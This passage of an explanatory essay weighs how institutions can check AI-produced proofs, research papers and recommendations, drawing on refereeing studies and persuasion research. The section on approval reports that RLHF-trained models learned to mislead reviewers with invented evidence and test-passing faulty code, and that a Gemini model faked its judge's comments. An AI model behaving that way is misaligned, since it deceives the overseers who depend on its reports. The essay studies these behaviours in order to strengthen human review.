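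Referees repeatedly found that the systems' solutions covered routine steps in great detail but glossed over the hardest ones. The justification for a key step might be an appeal to "standard arguments" or a citation of a paper that didn't contain the result. One rejected solution to a probability problem relied on a lemma supposedly taken from the literature, but referees constructed a counterexample to it. A reviewer who read only a random sample of pages could easily have been impressed by the work.

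The experts met for two days, using about 60 days of expert time in total, or a day and a half per solution. The table compares this with what the problems' contributors said about their own work and what the AI systems cost to run.

| Task | Approximate cost |
|---|---|
| A mathematician solves one of the problems | From a few hours to four or five months |
| Referees judge one AI solution | A day and a half of expert time |
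| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro writes one solution | $12 |
| UCLA's system, built on the same model, writes one solution | $480 |

Checking a solution was usually easier for a person than solving the problem, so the optimists are right about that. But checking took far more work than having ChatGPT write the solution. An institution has to worry mainly about this second comparison, because the amount of AI output determines how much there is to check.

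Two days was also fast, as reviewing a mathematical proof usually takes half a year or more, according to Scientific American. The magazine quotes one organiser, Lauren Williams, calling the grading "kind of a painful, thankless task". The organisers already had a human solution to every problem, an advantage that reviewers of a new recommendation don't have.

The third batch of problems, released on 14 October, was scored in a way that discouraged systems from wasting referees' time. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that correctness scores ran from −1 to 1 and that a system scored zero for declining to answer, so a bad proof could score worse than no proof. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got seven problems right, and a system called ProofCouncil got nine. Another system, built on Claude Opus 5.5, declined five problems and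 got three of the other five right. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) points out that a "correct" answer could still contain small errors. An institution choosing between systems could copy the scoring rule by counting a confident wrong recommendation as worse than "I don't know".

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, and that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results came with a proof in Lean, the proof assistant described earlier.

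For the formalised results, people mainly have to confirm that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims, and they can get this wrong. *Sorries Are Not the Hard Part* (Ilin and Nugent, 2026) describes a formal proof that Lean accepted without gaps, although an expert found serious problems in its definitions. In *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), people translated 50 published theorems into Lean and reviewed the translations. AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of the translations, which suggests that AI can help people check the statements.

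Liu reports that in November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, said he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude and released a Lean proof, reportedly 17 million lines long, with a short explanatory note. Reading it at one line a second without a break would take about 197 days. If the proof passes Lean's checks and states the hypothesis correctly, mathematicians can accept the result without reading the proof, though they may not understand why the result is true.

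The results without formal proofs need ordinary review. Within days, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 others. OpenAI says its own audit found the problems, according to Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. Infobae instead credits outside experts with finding the error behind the withdrawals. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some proofs to contain errors that may be serious. He is mainly concerned about the results that lack a Lean proof.

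Liu reports that the checking tool OSVerify found mistakes that OpenAI's model had missed in each of 11 OpenAI preprints. Liu presents OSVerify as his own group's tool, so someone independent should confirm how serious the mistakes are. In *What the Machine Invented*, Xie (2026) looked for useful new ideas in 38 of the 372 groups of results but didn't try to certify the proofs.

Most of the manuscripts are also unreadable, according to *Primes between 8th powers?* (2026), which says a journal would reject them without review. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician says a senior colleague tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and would have put it "straight into the bin". Rejecting an unreadable solution is a sensible way to protect an expert's time, but it doesn't show that the solution is wrong.

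If about half of the manuscripts still need a full check, and each check takes a day and a half, as in June, the checks would take about 540 days of expert time. This is probably an underestimate, since the June solutions were at most 12 pages. The experts are already busy. *K2-Horizon* (2026) notes that researchers posted 53% more papers to the preprint server arXiv in 2025 than in 2022, and 30% more in the first nine months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025.

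### Two research papers that experts rejected

AI research is harder to check than mathematics because much of it depends on choosing good experiments and interpreting them sensibly. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use for each paper, and graphics processors for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

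The agents did all the engineering. They fixed broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. The authors rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. In one, the agent tried a few ways of detecting unfamiliar data from a model's internal signals, found that they failed, and concluded that no such signal would work. The reviewer called this "a huge leap". A repeat of that project with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar faults.

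An engineer who checked only whether the code ran would have passed both papers. The expert reviewers noticed that the experiments couldn't support the conclusions, which is encouraging for human review. But the reviewers had spent months on the same question, and Kirgis and colleagues say that such grading takes experts days, which is why the study covered only two papers. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. Because both papers were plainly bad, the experiment didn't test whether the reviewers would have caught work that looks excellent but is wrong, which is what the sceptics worry about.

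Ordinary peer review would probably be a weaker check. Kirgis and colleagues cite tests in which the AI conference NeurIPS sent the same papers to two committees. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the conference had repeated the process.

AI reviewers raised many of the same criticisms as the human experts, but mixed the fatal ones with minor complaints. The agents then responded to objections about the basic design by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. A ministry or bank could make the same mistake by marking each objection in its record "addressed" because a new sentence acknowledges it. Since both papers deserved rejection, the experiment can't show whether the AI reviewers can recognise good work or simply reject everything.

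### What happens when approval is the goal

The errors discussed so far were accidental. Training can make errors harder to find. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs people approve of. The models answered questions about long passages and wrote computer programs, and people had a few minutes to judge whether each output was correct.

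After training, the models were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong outputs that people accepted as correct rose by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 points for the programs. Although nobody had told them to deceive anyone, the models had learned to pick out or invent supporting evidence and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests a reviewer would try.

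The researchers also trained models by rewarding them for matching the true answers. These models became more accurate, but human approval rose only slightly or fell, whereas in the other training it had risen without a gain in accuracy. On the reading questions, the reward didn't depend on how well the models explained their answers, and people often marked themselves unsure.

These models were small by today's standards, and the size of the effect may have changed. But the problem remains, since the Gemini model that Kenton and colleagues trained in 2026 learned to fake comments from its judge.

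An institution can create the same pressure without training anything. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 200 are wrong, and reviewers approve 95% of the right ones and 40% of the wrong ones, or 840 in all. The supplier then updates the system so that it argues better but is no more accurate, and reviewers now approve 64% of the wrong ones. Total approvals rise to 888. A manager who judges the system by its approval rate will think it has improved, but the institution now acts on 128 wrong recommendations instead of 80. To avoid this, the institution should choose and update systems using cases with known answers, and keep reviewers' approvals out of the supplier's training data.

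### When the AI is the better debater

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) found that AI systems were reliably more persuasive than skilled human persuaders across 18,978 written conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included professional canvassers, debaters from world championships and the winners of an online persuasion tournament. They could choose their issues, research them in advance and practise for hours, with £1,000 bonuses on offer.

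The AI's advantage seems to have come mostly from producing a lot of information quickly. Experts who then trained against the AI still lost, but they could match it when the researchers limited it to human speed and human-length messages.

A reviewer may be right to change their mind after hearing 20 relevant facts, but they can't check 20 facts during a conversation. A red team that argues live against an AI system could lose even when its objection is sound, because the system can answer every point at length before the team has time to check any of the answers.

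This is a reason for the deciding official not to chat with the system about its recommendation. The system can instead submit its case in writing, under the same word limit as the objectors, and the official can require a source for each disputed fact. An unanswered objection should stay open however many other points the system has answered. Hackenburg and colleagues' result suggests that limits on length and speed would reduce the system's advantage, although they didn't test these rules in an institution.

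### Can reviewers lose their skill?

All of this assumes reviewers stay good at the work, but using AI every day may make them worse at it. In 2025 Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues published a study of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. It covered 1,443 examinations done without AI in the three months before and the three months after its introduction.

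Before the doctors started using the AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients. After they started using it, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 patients they examined without it. The difference is 6 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5.

Doctors who get used to having growths pointed out may search less carefully on their own. But the study was observational, so the AI may not have caused the drop. The drop is a difference between the months before and after the AI arrived, which nobody could randomise, and there was no comparison group of doctors who never used it. The centres randomly assigned examinations to be done with or without AI, according to the date, only after it had arrived. They also did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including 734 with AI, compared with 795 in the first, and hurried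 doctors may miss more. Three months is also too short to show whether a loss of skill would last.

The possibility matters for institutional review because many of its safeguards depend on someone being able to work out the answer without the AI. Regular unaided practice is a plausible remedy. Reviewers could decide a share of their cases before seeing any recommendation, then compare their answers with the system's and with later events. In 2013 the American aviation regulator similarly encouraged airlines to have pilots fly by hand more often, after finding that errors in hand flying had increased. But the Polish study didn't test whether practice protects skill. New staff who have only worked with AI may first need to learn the job without it.

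An institution would also need to know whether its reviewers are losing skill. It would need about 820 cases reviewed without AI in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall as large as the Polish one, so it would have to pool results across reviewers. It could get an answer sooner by planting errors and sometimes having reviewers look for them without the AI's help.

### What reviewers can do when the content is beyond them

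In a hypothetical example, an AI system recommends that a water company change how it doses chlorine at its 12 treatment plants. The recommendation is based on a simulation that none of the company's engineers can follow.

Reviewers can ask the system to break its argument into smaller steps. The First Proof referees' experience suggests starting with the least explained step, rather than asking for more detail everywhere. If the system's explanation is that its flow model "follows standard methods", the engineers can ask which method, what it assumes about old pipes, and what result it gives for a single pipe they can measure. Smaller steps won't reveal a consideration that the system left out, and breaking an argument into small enough steps can make it too long to check.

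Engineers at a water company can also test an AI system's predictions without understanding how it makes them. Suppose they record 20 of its forecasts of whether chlorine at a distant tap will fall below the safe level, choosing days on which the company's current method is right only about 70% of the time. Getting at least 19 right would be impressive, because a method with 70% accuracy would do so less than 1% of the time. The engineers have to write down the forecasts in advance and count all of them. Results from 20 days without a flood are also weak evidence of how well the system would predict during one.

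If the forecasts hold up, the company can try the new dosing at one plant, with the old equipment ready and someone testing the water every hour. The engineers still don't know whether the simulation is right, but the trial limits how much harm an error can do before they find out. This works only if the harm would show up quickly and they could reverse it. If the new dosing slowly corroded the pipes, the trial might still look excellent for a year.

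The engineers can also refuse the change. If the system can't offer a step they can check, a forecast they can test or a trial they can stop, they should record that nobody has shown the change to be safe, not that it is dangerous. Refusing will sometimes mean that the company misses a real improvement. It may also be the wrong choice if the current dosing is already making people ill. The engineers then have to compare two risks they don't fully understand, and may reasonably choose the option they can reverse.
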